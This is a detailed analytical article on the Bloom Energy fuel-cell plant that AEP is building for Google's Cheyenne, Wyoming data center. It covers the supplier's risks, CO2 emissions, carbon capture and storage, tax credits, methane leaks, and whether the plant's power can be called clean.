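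Power Online's *NTT DATA Announces Agreement With Bloom Energy* describes a 900 MW agreement across several data centers around the world. ServerNews lists the deals with Nebius and the data center operator Equinix, as well as 2.45 GW for Project Jupiter, a site for OpenAI. Prior's *Nebius Group's New Jersey Data Center Deal* (2026) describes the Nebius data center as a 300 MW project, though its fuel cells may have a different capacity.

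| Customer or site | Announced size | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Up to 2.8 GW | 1.2 GW contracted; 1.6 GW intended |
| Project Jupiter | 2.45 GW | Share under firm order not disclosed |
| NTT DATA | 900 MW | Agreement signed; shipments start in 2027 |
| AEP, for Google at Cheyenne | 702 MW | Unconditional purchase, if the January order covers the whole plant |
| Nebius | 300 MW data center | Contract signed in May 2026; first power ready |
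| Equinix | More than 100 MW at 19 sites | Agreement signed; split not disclosed |

Cheyenne is fourth by announced size, but it may be the largest firm order for a single site, because Oracle and NTT DATA are spreading theirs over several sites. Project Jupiter would be more than three times as large if Bloom supplies all of it.

The table adds up to about 3.2 GW, excluding Project Jupiter and the uncontracted part of the Oracle deal. That is 19 months of production at 2 GW a year. Including Project Jupiter would raise the total to 5.65 GW, or nearly three years of production. Oracle builds data centers for OpenAI, so the Jupiter fuel cells could also fall under Oracle's 2.8 GW, and adding the two figures might count some of them twice. Bloom may not be short of capacity now, but it could be by the time Cheyenne needs its deliveries.

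### Doubts about the supplier

In 2024, Jefferies saw little value in AEP's agreement beyond the first 100 MW. AEP has since exercised a substantial part of its option on the rest. It doesn't appear to have taken the full gigawatt, but Jefferies badly underestimated how much AEP would want.

A more lasting worry is that the plant depends on one company. Only Bloom makes modules that fit its servers, and the plant will need new modules throughout the contract. Bloom lost $88 million in 2025, and by June 2026 its accumulated losses stood at $3.7 billion. Its finances have since improved quickly, with a profit of $250 million in the third quarter. It also held about $2.7 billion in cash in June, slightly more than its main debts. AEP's risk of losing its supplier looks much smaller than in 2024, but the contract runs for 20 years and Bloom has only just become profitable.

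Nobody has run Bloom's fuel cells for long at anything like this scale. When AEP signed the first agreement, Bloom had deployed 1.3 GW in total, and AEP's own experience came from a little over a dozen customer sites. Bloom argues that a large plant is the same small machine repeated many times. That is a good argument about the individual fuel-cell servers, but it is less reassuring about the shared gas supply and electrical controls, where one fault could affect hundreds of servers at once. Oracle's 1.2 GW should provide some experience before Cheyenne is finished, if any of its sites are comparably large.

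### What investors think

Bloom's shares rose nearly 60 percent the day after the 2024 agreement. Castelli liked the deal but warned that the shares might be overvalued. They rose another 14 percent, to $123.04, when AEP disclosed its purchase in January, Reuters reported.

By contrast, Bloom's shares fell 16.41 percent, to $167.52, on 5 November, the day Google announced its data center. But AI-related shares were falling generally after the midterm elections, in which the winning candidate for governor of Texas had campaigned for a moratorium on new data centers. Ehsan found no source that tied Bloom's fall to Google, and AEP, which is paying for the plant, fell by only 1.91 percent. Bloom's shares had also dropped about 7 percent in after-hours trading on 22 October, despite the company reporting that its revenue had risen 138 percent.

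*Bloom Energy Revenue Jumped 138%* (Jadeja, 2026) reports that Bloom's shares recovered sharply in a single session after falling for weeks. Even after the fall on 5 November, they were 36 percent above the $123.04 they had reached on the January news. Swings like these reflect what investors expect from the whole AI industry, so they are poor evidence about one power plant.

### AEP's other equipment

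AEP is relying on other equipment for most of its growth. It has secured 13 GW of turbines, more than 18 times the capacity of the Cheyenne plant. It also has an agreement with Mainspring Energy, running through 2034, for up to 1.6 GW of linear generators. These machines compress a mixture of fuel and air until the mixture reacts without a flame, and the expanding gas pushes magnets back and forth through copper coils to make electricity.

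As with Bloom in 2024, AEP has started with a small part of the total, buying only 190 MW from Mainspring so far, for delivery from 2027, according to Power Online's *Mainspring Energy Signs Landmark 1.6 GW Agreement With AEP* (2026). The possible 960 MW nuclear plant with Amazon that Walton describes is a much slower option.

These purchases partly protect AEP if Bloom disappoints, but they also fit the speed argument. A utility that expects demand to grow for a decade can wait for most of its turbines and pay more for faster equipment where a customer can't wait. Mainspring's generators could eventually weaken Bloom's position, because they too come in small factory-made units and would give AEP another quick way to serve new data centers.

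## How much carbon dioxide the plant makes and how it is to be captured

Each million Btu of natural gas that the Cheyenne plant uses would make about 53 kg of carbon dioxide (CO₂). At the lifetime average heat rate, and without any capture, that comes to:

7 million Btu per MWh × 53 kg per million Btu ≈ 371 kg per MWh

5.84 million MWh × 371 kg ≈ 2.17 million tonnes a year

The plant would produce about 43 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years, with annual emissions roughly equal to those of 470,000 typical American cars. The rate would rise as the cells age, from about 310 kg per MWh at the data sheet's best efficiency to about 420 kg just before the modules are due for replacement. A new combined-cycle gas plant emits about 334 kg per MWh, so without capture the fuel cells would be slightly worse for the climate than the neighboring turbines.

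Google and AEP plan to use carbon capture and storage, which means separating the CO₂ from the exhaust and injecting it deep underground for permanent storage. They have not published a capture rate, but the effect of different rates is easy to work out:

| Share captured | Stored (million tonnes a year) | Still emitted (million tonnes a year) | Still emitted per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.17 | 371 kg |
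| 60% | 1.30 | 0.87 | 148 kg |
| 90% | 1.95 | 0.22 | 37 kg |
| 95% | 2.06 | 0.11 | 19 kg |

Raising the capture rate from 90 to 95 percent halves the carbon dioxide that reaches the air. These figures leave out the energy that capture uses.

### Why capture is easier here than at a turbine

A gas turbine takes in far more air than it needs to burn its fuel, so only about 4 percent of its exhaust is CO₂ and most of the rest is nitrogen. To capture the CO₂, the owner usually passes the exhaust through a liquid solvent that absorbs the CO₂, then heats the solvent to release it. The heating takes a lot of steam that could otherwise have made electricity.

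Because a fuel cell's ceramic keeps nitrogen out, the spent fuel leaves the anode as a mixture of steam, CO₂ and some leftover hydrogen and carbon monoxide. *Project Tembo*, an entry in a database of carbon storage projects, puts the mixture's CO₂ concentration at about 12 times that of ordinary combustion exhaust. The figure is plausible if some of the steam has already condensed, which raises the CO₂ concentration. Before any steam condenses, the mixture can be at most one-third CO₂, or about eight times the level in turbine exhaust, because the cell makes two molecules of steam for every molecule of CO₂.

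This advantage disappears if the spent fuel mixes with the spent air. Fuel-cell systems without capture often burn their leftover fuel in that air, which mixes the carbon dioxide with nitrogen. To capture the carbon dioxide, AEP would need servers with a separate outlet for the spent fuel, as well as pipes to collect the gas from more than 2,000 servers across 87 acres. AEP has not said whether the servers it ordered have that outlet.

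The table below gives rough engineering values for the energy each step needs, assuming that the cells leave 15 percent of their fuel unused and that the storage site is fairly close.

| Step | What happens | Electricity per tonne of CO₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Burning the leftover fuel | Nearly pure oxygen turns the remaining hydrogen and carbon monoxide into steam and CO₂ | 45 kWh, mostly to make the oxygen |
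| Condensing and drying | Cooling turns the steam to water, and a drying agent takes out the last of it, because wet CO₂ corrodes steel | 10 kWh |
| Compression | Compressors raise the CO₂ to more than 100 times atmospheric pressure, so that it becomes nearly as dense as a liquid | 100 kWh |
| Transport and injection | A pipeline takes the CO₂ to a well, where the pressure pushes it into porous rock | 5 kWh |

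The total is about 160 kWh per tonne. At 90 percent capture:

1.95 million tonnes × 160 kWh ≈ 312,000 MWh a year

That is about 5 percent of the plant's output, or an average of 36 MW. Solvent capture at a combined-cycle plant typically uses 10 percent or more of the plant's output. If the capture equipment draws its power from the fuel cells, Google would receive less than 702 MW, unless AEP has already subtracted that power from the figure.

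Condensing the steam would also produce up to 470 million gallons of water a year, about one and a half times what the campus's permanent well may pump. The plant would have to treat or dispose of this water, though the region is dry and other users may well want it.

Once the CO₂ is free of nitrogen, capturing well over 90 percent of a server's output should be technically possible. A much lower rate for the whole plant would more likely mean that the owners had connected only some of the servers to the capture equipment, or that the compressors were often out of service.

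### What Google and AEP have promised

AEP announced in October that the plant would include carbon capture, aiming for near-zero life-cycle emissions. Williams noted at the time that AEP had not specified the capture technology, the capture rate, or how the CO₂ would be transported and stored. Google also pledged in November to capture CO₂ emissions, according to Bleizeffer (2026) in *Google commits to spending $17B on AI data centers in Wyoming*. Ehsan writes that the plan is for Tallgrass's Eastern Wyoming Sequestration Hub to store "most of" the plant's emissions.

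"Most" could mean 51 percent or 95 percent. Google's earlier capture deal gives some idea of what it looks for. It agreed to buy most of the output of Broadwing Energy, a planned gas plant in Decatur, Illinois, that would capture about 90 percent of its CO₂, according to Google's *Our first carbon capture and storage project*. Google has not promised the same rate for Cheyenne.

Cheyenne brings Google's contracted capacity with carbon capture to nearly 1 GW, according to the November announcement as reported in Sina's *谷歌将向怀俄明州数据中心投资170亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. This figure most likely describes how much power Google buys from plants with capture, in which case it doesn't indicate the capture rate. The Illinois plant is to be 400 MW, and Google has agreed to buy "most" of its power. All of Cheyenne's 702 MW plus about three-quarters of the Illinois output would make 1 GW. Ninety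 percent of the two plants' combined capacity would also come to just under 1 GW, but that would be an odd way to count contracted capacity.

### Would capture start with the plant?

Neither company has given a start date for carbon capture. When Crusoe and Tallgrass announced the campus in 2025, they promoted the nearby hub as a source of "long-term carbon capture solutions", according to *Crusoe and Tallgrass Announce AI Data Center in Wyoming*, published by the local economic development group Cheyenne LEADS. Utility Dive pointed out that the announcement did not specifically call for immediate capture. On 6 November 2026, the day after Google's announcement, Crusoe was still describing a "long-term roadmap" for capture.

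Crusoe had left the project by then and was describing the power strategy for the whole campus, including the turbines, so its "long-term" may apply mainly to the turbines. Google's plan for the fuel cells is firmer but still has no public date.

Capture will probably start later than the fuel cells do. The investment tax credit gives AEP a strong reason to finish the fuel cells by the end of 2028, but AEP has no comparable reason to finish the capture equipment by then. The developers at Decatur plan a gap of only a few months, with the power plant starting in late 2029 and capture fully running by early 2030. For each year the finished Cheyenne plant ran without capture, it would release nearly 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that 90 percent capture would have stored.

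The plan does not cover Tallgrass's gas turbines, for which capture was still under engineering study in November, according to Ehsan. At that stage, an owner is working out the design and cost and can still decide against capture. If the two large combined-cycle units ran as steadily as the fuel cells, they could emit about 3.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about 50% more than the fuel cells would emit without capture.

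The site's air permit lists potential greenhouse gas emissions of 10.4 million US tons (about 9.4 million tonnes) a year, according to measuredai. This ceiling is based on heavy use of everything in the permit, and actual emissions should be well below it. The fuel cells' 2.17 million tonnes would be less than a quarter of the ceiling.

### The storage hub

Tallgrass developed the hub in the Denver-Julesburg Basin, a deep bowl of layered rock under northeastern Colorado and the neighboring corners of Wyoming and Nebraska. It designed the hub to take CO₂ from several states. A Wyoming Energy Authority grant helped pay for the hub's development, including a test well to examine the rock, according to JPT's *Tallgrass Awarded Grant by Wyoming for CCS Plant*.

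The hub's central site is a compression station that captures no CO₂ itself, as measuredai explained in replies to readers of its August article. The station receives CO₂ from other companies' plants and sends it to separate injection sites, which have their own permits. Wyoming's environmental regulator has taken six air-permit actions on the station since June 2024. Under US law, the wells need Class VI permits, which cover permanent CO₂ storage and include rules to protect drinking water. The file that measuredai found covers six wells designed for 5.1 million tonnes a year.

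The hub is already connected to two sources, both in Nebraska. Tallgrass brings the CO₂ west through Trailblazer, a pipeline of about 400 miles that used to carry natural gas. The stated sources for the hub are ethanol, ammonia and power plants. CO₂ is easiest to capture from ethanol plants, because fermentation gives off almost pure CO₂.

The hub's performance is hard to judge because public accounts give its design capacity but not the amount it has stored. Carbon dioxide from two Nebraska sources is also a modest test of wells designed for 5.1 million tonnes a year.

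At 90 percent capture, CO₂ from the Cheyenne plant's fuel cells would use 38 percent of the wells' design capacity, or a little over two of the six wells. Adding 90 percent of the large turbines' CO₂ would bring the total to about 4.8 million tonnes, leaving almost no room for CO₂ from Nebraska. If Tallgrass decides to capture the turbines' CO₂, it will probably need more wells.

The connection between the plant and the hub is missing. According to the *Project Tembo* entry, the CO₂ is expected to travel through Trailblazer, but it first has to get from the fuel-cell yards to that pipeline or to the compression station. In the same replies, measuredai wrote that it had seen no filing for a line east from the campus, and that the hub's records contained no plans involving a power plant in Laramie County.

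One of the readers, who runs a ranch across from the compression station, had heard otherwise from contractors and employees. They had said that CO₂ from the data center's power plant was part of the plan, that more wells would follow north of Interstate 80, and that an expansion of the station was already under way. The rancher also complained of a lack of public meetings and oversight. measuredai could not verify what the employees had said. Google's announcement has since confirmed that the power plant's CO₂ is part of the plan, but the project is still some way from having a permitted pipeline.

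The companies may have filed more documents since the summer. AEP has not named a contractor to build the capture equipment. Chart Industries, which makes equipment for cooling and compressing gases, is an obvious candidate because Bloom announced a partnership with it in 2025.

### Has anyone done this before?

No company has publicly reported capturing and storing CO₂ from solid oxide fuel cells near this scale. ExxonMobil and the manufacturer FuelCell Energy have pursued a pilot at a refinery in Rotterdam, but it uses a different kind of fuel cell, which captures CO₂ from other equipment's exhaust. Even a fully successful pilot would therefore be weak evidence that capture will work at the Cheyenne plant.

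There is also little experience of capturing CO₂ from gas turbines. A plant in Bellingham, Massachusetts, captured about 330 tonnes of CO₂ a day from part of its exhaust between 1991 and 2005 and sold it, mainly for food and drink. At 90 percent capture, the Cheyenne plant would capture an average of more than 5,300 tonnes a day, 16 times as much.

Coal plants have come closer. Petra Nova in Texas, which opened in 2017, was built to capture 1.4 million tonnes a year. Its owners sold the CO₂ to an oil field, and they shut the capture unit from 2020 to 2023 after oil prices fell. Boundary Dam in Saskatchewan has run since 2014 and has usually captured less than the 1 million tonnes a year it was designed for. Both use solvents, so their chemical problems would not carry over to Cheyenne, but the economics could still change there, or the equipment could spend too much time out of service.

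Engineers are familiar with each part of the Cheyenne system. Industrial companies have made oxygen, dried CO₂ and compressed it for decades. The new tasks are collecting the CO₂ from thousands of small machines and keeping the whole system running for 20 years.

Storage has a longer record. Decarbonfuse's *Google’s Illinois deal just gave CCS its first real market*, an article on a trade site, reports that the agricultural company Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) has injected CO₂ at Decatur since 2011 and stored more than 4 million tonnes. ADM's wells there would also serve Google's Illinois plant. Cheyenne would inject about as much in two years. Decarbonfuse treats the Decatur record as a sign of geological credibility, but the Associated Press's *Google touts fossil fuel-powered data center with almost no emissions* (2025) reported that some of the CO₂ had moved into an area where ADM had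 no approval to store it. The US Environmental Protection Agency required better monitoring in 2025. This is a smaller failure than a leak to the air, because CO₂ that moves sideways underground has not necessarily escaped. But it shows that operators cannot fully predict where the gas will go, even at a site where government geologists were involved from the start.

The Illinois plant could be a useful test for Cheyenne's turbines because it would use the same Mitsubishi model as Tallgrass's two large units. Power Magazine described it as potentially one of the first commercial-scale US gas plants of its kind with capture and dedicated storage. Google would learn much less from it about the fuel cells, and the results would come after the Cheyenne plant is due to be finished.

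At least five US projects under consideration in April 2026 would capture CO₂ from gas plants connected to data centers, according to Axios' *AI surge gives carbon capture a new push* (2026). They included the Illinois plant, another in Nebraska that Google was reportedly behind, and projects by ExxonMobil and Chevron. Bloom's Sridhar told Axios that big technology companies "will be the leaders in demonstrating carbon capture". His company sells the equipment, but he may be right, since few other electricity buyers would pay extra for carbon capture.

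### The tax credit for stored carbon

The federal government pays for much of this through a tax credit under section 45Q of the tax code. The credit is worth $85 for each tonne of CO₂ stored underground if the builder meets wage and apprenticeship rules like those for the investment credit, and $17 otherwise. The rate rises with inflation from 2027. Owners can claim the credit for 12 years after the capture equipment enters service if construction begins before 2033.

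At 90 percent capture and $85 a tonne, the Cheyenne plant would earn:

1.95 million tonnes × $85 ≈ $166 million a year

That is about $28 for each megawatt-hour the plant generates, or $2 billion over 12 years before inflation. The amount would be $111 million a year at 60 percent capture and $175 million at 95 percent. The owners, however, have to pay for the equipment, the pipeline and the storage. The electricity alone would cost about $15 per tonne at the $91 per MWh estimated earlier.

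To qualify for the credit, capture equipment at a power plant must also be designed to capture at least 75 percent of the CO₂ from the generating unit it serves. If the whole Cheyenne plant counts as one unit, a system that captures 60 percent would not qualify. If each power block counts separately, the owners could fit two-thirds of the blocks with 90 percent capture, capture 60 percent of the plant's CO₂ and still claim the credit. The credit therefore favors a high capture rate wherever the owners install the equipment, but does not necessarily encourage them to install it throughout the plant.

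The owner of the capture equipment can claim the credit or pass it to the company that stores the CO₂. AEP and Tallgrass have not said how they would divide the credit.

The owners could probably claim both the storage credit and the investment tax credit, because AEP appears to be using the older version of the investment credit. Only the newer version's rules exclude a facility that receives the storage credit.

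If the owners had to choose, they would probably take the investment credit, which could be worth up to $1.2 billion as soon as the plant enters service. The capture credit's 12 annual payments of $166 million are worth about as much at the start, $1.25 billion at 8 percent interest, but the owners would first have to spend heavily on capture to get them. If they took the investment credit, the promise to capture CO₂ would depend on Google's willingness to pay for it.

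If capture began in 2029, the storage credit would run out around 2041, about seven years before Google's contract ends. The owners would then make more money by switching off the capture equipment and selling the electricity it had been using. A requirement in the contract to keep capturing would prevent that, but neither side has disclosed one.

### Methane that leaks on the way

Carbon capture at the plant does not prevent natural gas from leaking before it gets there. Natural gas is mostly methane, which warms the climate far more strongly than CO₂ but breaks down in the air within a decade or so. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, estimates that a tonne of methane from fossil fuels has the same warming effect as about 30 tonnes of CO₂ over 100 years, or about 82.5 tonnes over 20 years.

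Measured leak rates differ widely. *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (Alvarez et al., 2018) estimated that 2.3 percent of US gas production escaped in 2015, about 60 percent more than the government's inventory showed. The estimate combined ground measurements at individual facilities and was checked against aircraft surveys of whole producing areas.

Sherwin and colleagues (2024), in *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements*, used aircraft to look for large leaks in six regions and computer simulations to estimate those too small to see from the air. The average leak rate was 2.95 percent, roughly three times the government's figure. Rates ranged from 0.75 percent in a region that mainly produces gas to 9.63 percent in a fast-growing oil field. Oil producers often treat gas as a by-product, so the average may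 be too high for a plant supplied mostly from gas fields.

As a worked example, the fuel cells would use 40.9 trillion Btu of gas a year, which is about 777,000 tonnes if it is all methane. For that much to arrive after 2.3 percent has leaked, producers have to extract slightly more:

777,000 ÷ (1 − 0.023) ≈ 795,300 tonnes

So about 18,300 tonnes would escape each year. Multiplying by the two warming values gives:

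18,300 × 30 ≈ 0.55 million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent over 100 years

18,300 × 82.5 ≈ 1.51 million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent over 20 years

| Leak rate | Methane lost (tonnes a year) | CO₂ equivalent, 100-year value | CO₂ equivalent, 20-year value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, close to the government inventory | 7,800 | 0.23 million tonnes | 0.65 million tonnes |
| 2.3%, Alvarez and colleagues | 18,300 | 0.55 million tonnes | 1.51 million tonnes |
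| 2.95%, Sherwin and colleagues | 23,600 | 0.71 million tonnes | 1.95 million tonnes |

At 90 percent capture, the plant itself would still emit 0.22 million tonnes of CO₂ a year. At a 2.3 percent leak rate, the leaked methane would cause more than twice as much warming as that CO₂ over 100 years, and about seven times as much over 20. Counting both gases, capture would cut the plant's total warming effect by about 72 percent over 100 years and 53 percent over 20.

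This makes AEP's aim of near-zero life-cycle emissions very hard to meet. Even if the plant captured all its CO₂, a 2.3 percent methane leak rate would leave about 94 kg of CO₂ equivalent per MWh on the 100-year measure. The leak rate would have to be below about 0.9 percent for the methane to cause less warming than the CO₂ that escapes at 90 percent capture. Some gas fields leak less than that, and a buyer can choose gas from producers that measure and repair their leaks. The pipeline that would supply the site, Rockies Express, starts in northwestern Colorado, according to measuredai, but AEP and Google have not said whose gas the plant would use.

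## Whether the power can be called clean

Whether the Cheyenne plant's electricity would be clean depends on what "clean" means, how much carbon dioxide (CO₂) the plant captures, and whether the count includes methane leaks. Companies use several overlapping labels:

- Renewable power comes from a source that nature replenishes, such as wind, sunlight or flowing water.
- Carbon-free power comes from a source that emits no CO₂ while it runs. Nuclear power qualifies, although uranium is not renewable.
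- Low-carbon power emits much less CO₂ per megawatt-hour than ordinary fossil-fuel plants. There is no agreed limit.
- Clean firm power is carbon-free or low-carbon, and also available at any hour and in any season.
- Net-zero usually describes a company or a country, which must remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it still emits.

| | No capture | 90% capture | 90% capture, counting leaked methane |
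|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions per MWh | 371 kg | 37 kg | 131 kg |
| Renewable? | No | No | No |
| Carbon-free? | No | No | No |
| Low-carbon? | No | Yes | Arguably |
| Clean firm? | Firm, but not clean | Yes | Arguably |
| Removals needed for net-zero | 2.17 million tonnes a year | 0.22 million | 0.77 million |

The figures in the last column are based on an assumed gas leak rate of 2.3 percent and the leaked gas's warming over 100 years. If warming were measured over 20 years instead, the 131 kg figure would be 296 kg.

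"Low-carbon" is the hardest label to judge. If the warming from methane leaks is included and measured over 100 years, the fuel cells with capture would emit 131 kg per MWh, less than a third of the roughly 419 kg from a new combined-cycle gas plant without capture. Over 20 years, their effect would be about half the gas plant's. With gas from a field that leaked only 0.5 percent, the 131 kg would drop to 57 kg. Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy calls it an open question how much CO₂ companies that keep using fossil fuels must capture, and how much methane they can be allowed to leak.

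Google has used "carbon-free" inconsistently. Its *Innovating across our operations and supply chain* lists solar, wind, hydropower, nuclear and geothermal power under that label, but not gas with carbon capture. Three years earlier, *The Corporate Role in Accelerating Advanced Clean Electricity Technologies* (2023) included gas with capture among the technologies that could help the company run entirely on carbon-free energy. "Clean firm" suits the Cheyenne plant better than "carbon-free", provided the capture works.

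### Google's targets for 2030

Google has two climate targets for 2030, which it now calls "ambitions". According to Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, they are:

- to reach net-zero emissions across its operations and supply chain, by cutting emissions to half their 2019 level and paying for carbon removal to neutralize the rest;
- to run on carbon-free energy around the clock on every grid where it operates.

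In 2023, Google called the second one a "goal". Google's chief sustainability officer describes both as "intentionally aspirational" in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026) and writes that reaching them is getting harder.

Google's target of cutting its emissions to half their 2019 level by 2030 looks out of reach. Its emissions rose 18 percent in 2025, to 81 percent above the 2019 level, the trade site ESG Dive reported, so it would have to cut them by 72 percent in five years. Most of the increase came from its supply chain, particularly from making computer hardware and building data centers. Emissions from the electricity it buys fell 3 percent, even though it used 37 percent more electricity.

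Google reports that in 2025 it bought enough renewable energy to match 100 percent of its electricity use, for the ninth year running. But it also reports that only about 65 percent of its electricity was carbon-free when measured hour by hour, down from 66 percent in 2024.

### Yearly and hourly matching

Yearly matching compares the electricity a company uses in a year with the clean energy it buys that year. Hourly matching checks whether clean power was available on the same grid when the company needed it.

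Suppose a data center uses a steady 100 MW and buys the output of a solar farm that averages 240 MW over ten hours of daylight:

| Part of the day | Data center uses | Solar farm produces | Solar power used at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours of daylight | 1,000 MWh | 2,400 MWh | 1,000 MWh |
| 14 hours of darkness | 1,400 MWh | 0 | 0 |
| Whole day | 2,400 MWh | 2,400 MWh | 1,000 MWh |

If every day were the same, yearly matching would give 100 percent. Hourly matching would give 1,000 MWh ÷ 2,400 MWh, or about 42 percent. If gas fuel cells without capture supplied the other 1,400 MWh, they would emit about 520 tonnes of CO₂ a night, which the yearly score would not reflect.

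Yearly matching can still lower emissions if the 1,400 MWh of surplus power that the solar farm sends to other customers replaces coal or gas. The benefit shrinks as a region adds solar power, because more of the surplus arrives when the grid already has plenty.

Under the present rules of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the accounting standard most large companies use, Google could buy renewable certificates from elsewhere in the country and report the Cheyenne plant's electricity as having no emissions. A proposed change to the protocol would move toward hourly matching, in which companies match the electricity they use with clean electricity made in the same hour. Hourly matching on the local grid would make it much harder for Google to report the plant's electricity that way. Google has started buying certificates that record the hour in which a plant made clean electricity, according to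 Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*.

### What Cheyenne would do to Google's figures

Google's data centers used 42 million MWh in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026). At 65 percent, about 27.3 million MWh of that was carbon-free. Adding the fuel cells' 5.84 million MWh, and counting none of it as carbon-free, would lower the share to 57 percent:

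27.3 ÷ (42 + 5.84) ≈ 57 percent

If gas supplied the whole Cheyenne campus, which was estimated earlier to use 12.6 million MWh a year, the carbon-free share would drop to 50 percent. Google will have added more clean power by the time the campus opens, so the reported share may not fall that far. But to make up for the fuel cells alone, Google would need another 3.8 million MWh of carbon-free power a year, during hours when its other data centers now lack it.

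The effect on Google's emissions depends much more on capture. Brandt describes 41 million tonnes as roughly three times Google's own emissions, which implies a total of about 14 million. About a fifth of that, 2.8 million tonnes, comes from Google's operations and purchased electricity. Without capture or certificates, the fuel cells would add 2.17 million tonnes to that 2.8 million, an increase of 78 percent. With 90 percent capture, the increase would be about 8 percent.

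Google also plans to start counting carbon removal toward its target in 2030. It has contracts to remove 1.38 million tonnes of CO₂, ESG Dive reported. That would offset about six years of the plant's emissions with 90 percent capture, but less than eight months without capture.

### Google's rules for gas, and the Illinois plant

In its 2023 paper, Google said that gas plants with carbon capture must have a high capture rate and store the CO₂ permanently in secure rock formations, and that emissions from producing the fuel, such as methane leaks, must be considered and minimized. Google gave no minimum capture rate or maximum leak rate, but it expected newer methods to capture more than 95 percent in the near term, so "high" presumably means close to that.

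In October 2025, Google announced its first purchase of this kind, from the Broadwing plant in Decatur, Illinois. The public plans for Broadwing are much more specific than those for Cheyenne:

| | Broadwing | Cheyenne |
|---|---|---|
| Capture rate | About 90% | Not published |
| Capture method | Liquid solvent, using Mitsubishi equipment | Not published |
| Start of capture | Early 2030, soon after the plant opens | Not published |
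| Storage | Wells next to the plant | Tallgrass's hub; connecting pipeline not yet public |

Mitsubishi will guarantee the performance of Broadwing's capture system, according to Carbon Direct's *Capture committed*. Carbon Direct advises companies on carbon capture, so it has an interest in promoting such deals, but the guarantee gives Mitsubishi a financial reason to make the equipment work.

Broadwing will also issue certificates that state how much CO₂ the plant emits per megawatt-hour. According to Power Magazine's *Google Commits to First U.S. Gas-Fired Power Plant with Integrated CCS*, the rules require independent checks of generation, capture, transport and storage. Google could then report the plant's remaining emissions instead of counting its power as carbon-free. The magazine does not list gas production among the checks, so Google would probably count methane leaks separately,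 as supply-chain emissions.

Illinois People's Action, a local group critical of Broadwing, cites a report that earlier carbon capture at the Decatur site took only 10 to 12 percent of the whole facility's emissions, according to Cleanview's *The Role of Natural Gas in Google's Data Center Expansion* (2026). The earlier project captured CO₂ only from ethanol production, one part of a large industrial site, so the low share is little evidence of what Broadwing's equipment can do. Readers need to know which emissions a capture rate covers. At Cheyenne, for example, a 90 percent rate for the fuel cells would leave out the turbines next door.

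Google may well intend to apply the Illinois standard in Wyoming. The fuel cells' concentrated exhaust should make 90 percent capture easier to reach than at Broadwing. But neither Google nor AEP has published a capture rate, so 90 percent is only a reasonable assumption.

### Cleaner than what?

When Bloom Energy announced the AEP order in 2024, it said the fuel cells would emit 34 percent less CO₂ than the "displaced marginal generation resources" in PJM, the grid that covers much of the eastern United States. Marginal plants are those that produce less when another source is added to the grid, and in PJM they are usually gas plants and sometimes coal plants. Bloom's claim implies that they emit about 470 to 560 kg of CO₂ per MWh, depending on which efficiency it used for its fuel cells.

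That comparison was reasonable for the original plan, because AEP serves several states within PJM. It doesn't apply to Cheyenne, which is on a different grid. The fuel cells there would also serve a new customer, so starting them up wouldn't necessarily make any existing plant run less.

The table compares the fuel cells with other possible baselines, leaving out methane leaks:

| What the fuel cells would replace | Its CO₂ per MWh | Fuel cells without capture | Fuel cells with 90% capture |
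|---|---|---|---|
| An existing coal plant | About 1,000 kg | 63% lower | 96% lower |
| Simple-cycle gas turbines | About 520 kg | 29% lower | 93% lower |
| A new combined-cycle plant | 334 kg | 11% higher | 89% lower |
| Wind power, or no new data center | 0 | 371 kg higher | 37 kg higher |

The better baseline for judging the fuel cells' emissions is what Google would otherwise have bought for this site, most likely more gas turbines, because the state's grid could not have supplied the whole campus. Wyoming still gets much of its electricity from coal, so a seller who used the grid as the baseline could claim a large cut in emissions.

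The kind of turbine would probably have changed over time. A new combined-cycle plant might not have been ready until early 2031, so suppose simple-cycle turbines had done the job for two years and a combined-cycle plant for the next 18. Without capture, the fuel cells would save about 0.87 million tonnes of CO₂ a year in the first period, then emit 0.22 million more in each later year:

(18 × 0.22) − (2 × 0.87) ≈ 2.2 million tonnes more over 20 years

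That is about 5 percent of the plant's total emissions without carbon capture, so the fuel cells and turbines would emit nearly the same amount without it. Whether the fuel cells can be called cleaner therefore depends almost entirely on capture.

If Google would otherwise have built somewhere with cleaner power, or not built at all, the right baseline is even lower. Google's targets support this stricter comparison because they are for carbon-free power, not just an improvement on ordinary gas.

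### A first test of capture

Supporters argue that someone has to pay for early capture projects before the technology can become cheaper. Axios reported in April 2026 that no gas plant operating in the United States had capture equipment. Michael Terrell, Google's head of advanced energy, said then that the technology had "a long way to go" before companies could use it at commercial scale, and that Google would help it reach that scale.

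The Global CCS Institute (2026), which promotes carbon capture, expects costs to fall as more plants open, but warns that the first ones are more likely to perform poorly and incur unexpected costs. Capture, transport and storage must also all be ready before the system can work. The Cheyenne project would test a different system from the one most gas plants need, so its lessons would mainly help other fuel-cell projects. There could still be many of those, since Bloom says it is discussing capture with many of the largest technology companies.

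Rob Joyce, who directs the Sierra Club's Wyoming chapter, doubts such promises. He told WyoFile there was no assurance that developers would capture emissions as they claimed, though he appears to have been discussing a different proposed gas plant in the state. The industry's record supports him. Carbon Direct's own experts wrote in 2025 that "capture-ready" plants, designed so that developers can add capture later, "rarely deliver" because nobody had been willing to pay the extra cost.

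Google's money could make Cheyenne different, and Google has publicly pledged more than a capture-ready plant. But a buyer that pays for capture can also decide how much to buy. The best answer to Joyce would be a contract with a minimum capture rate and a penalty for missing it.

### Twenty years of gas

Johanna Fornberg, a senior researcher at Greenpeace USA, warned that large AI investments could lock states into decades of dependence on fossil fuels, Construction Owners reported. Inside Climate News' *Wyoming County Approves Construction of What Could Become the Largest Data Center* reports that when Crusoe and Tallgrass announced the campus, Wyoming's governor, Mark Gordon, called it exciting for "Wyoming natural gas producers".

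Brandt told Trellis that Google had not ruled out using gas at new data centers in the short term, given "market realities", while it invests in alternatives. That is a fair defense of a temporary supply, but it applies poorly to the Cheyenne contract, because about 18 of the 20 years would come after 2030 and the take-or-pay terms would make it expensive to switch to something cleaner.

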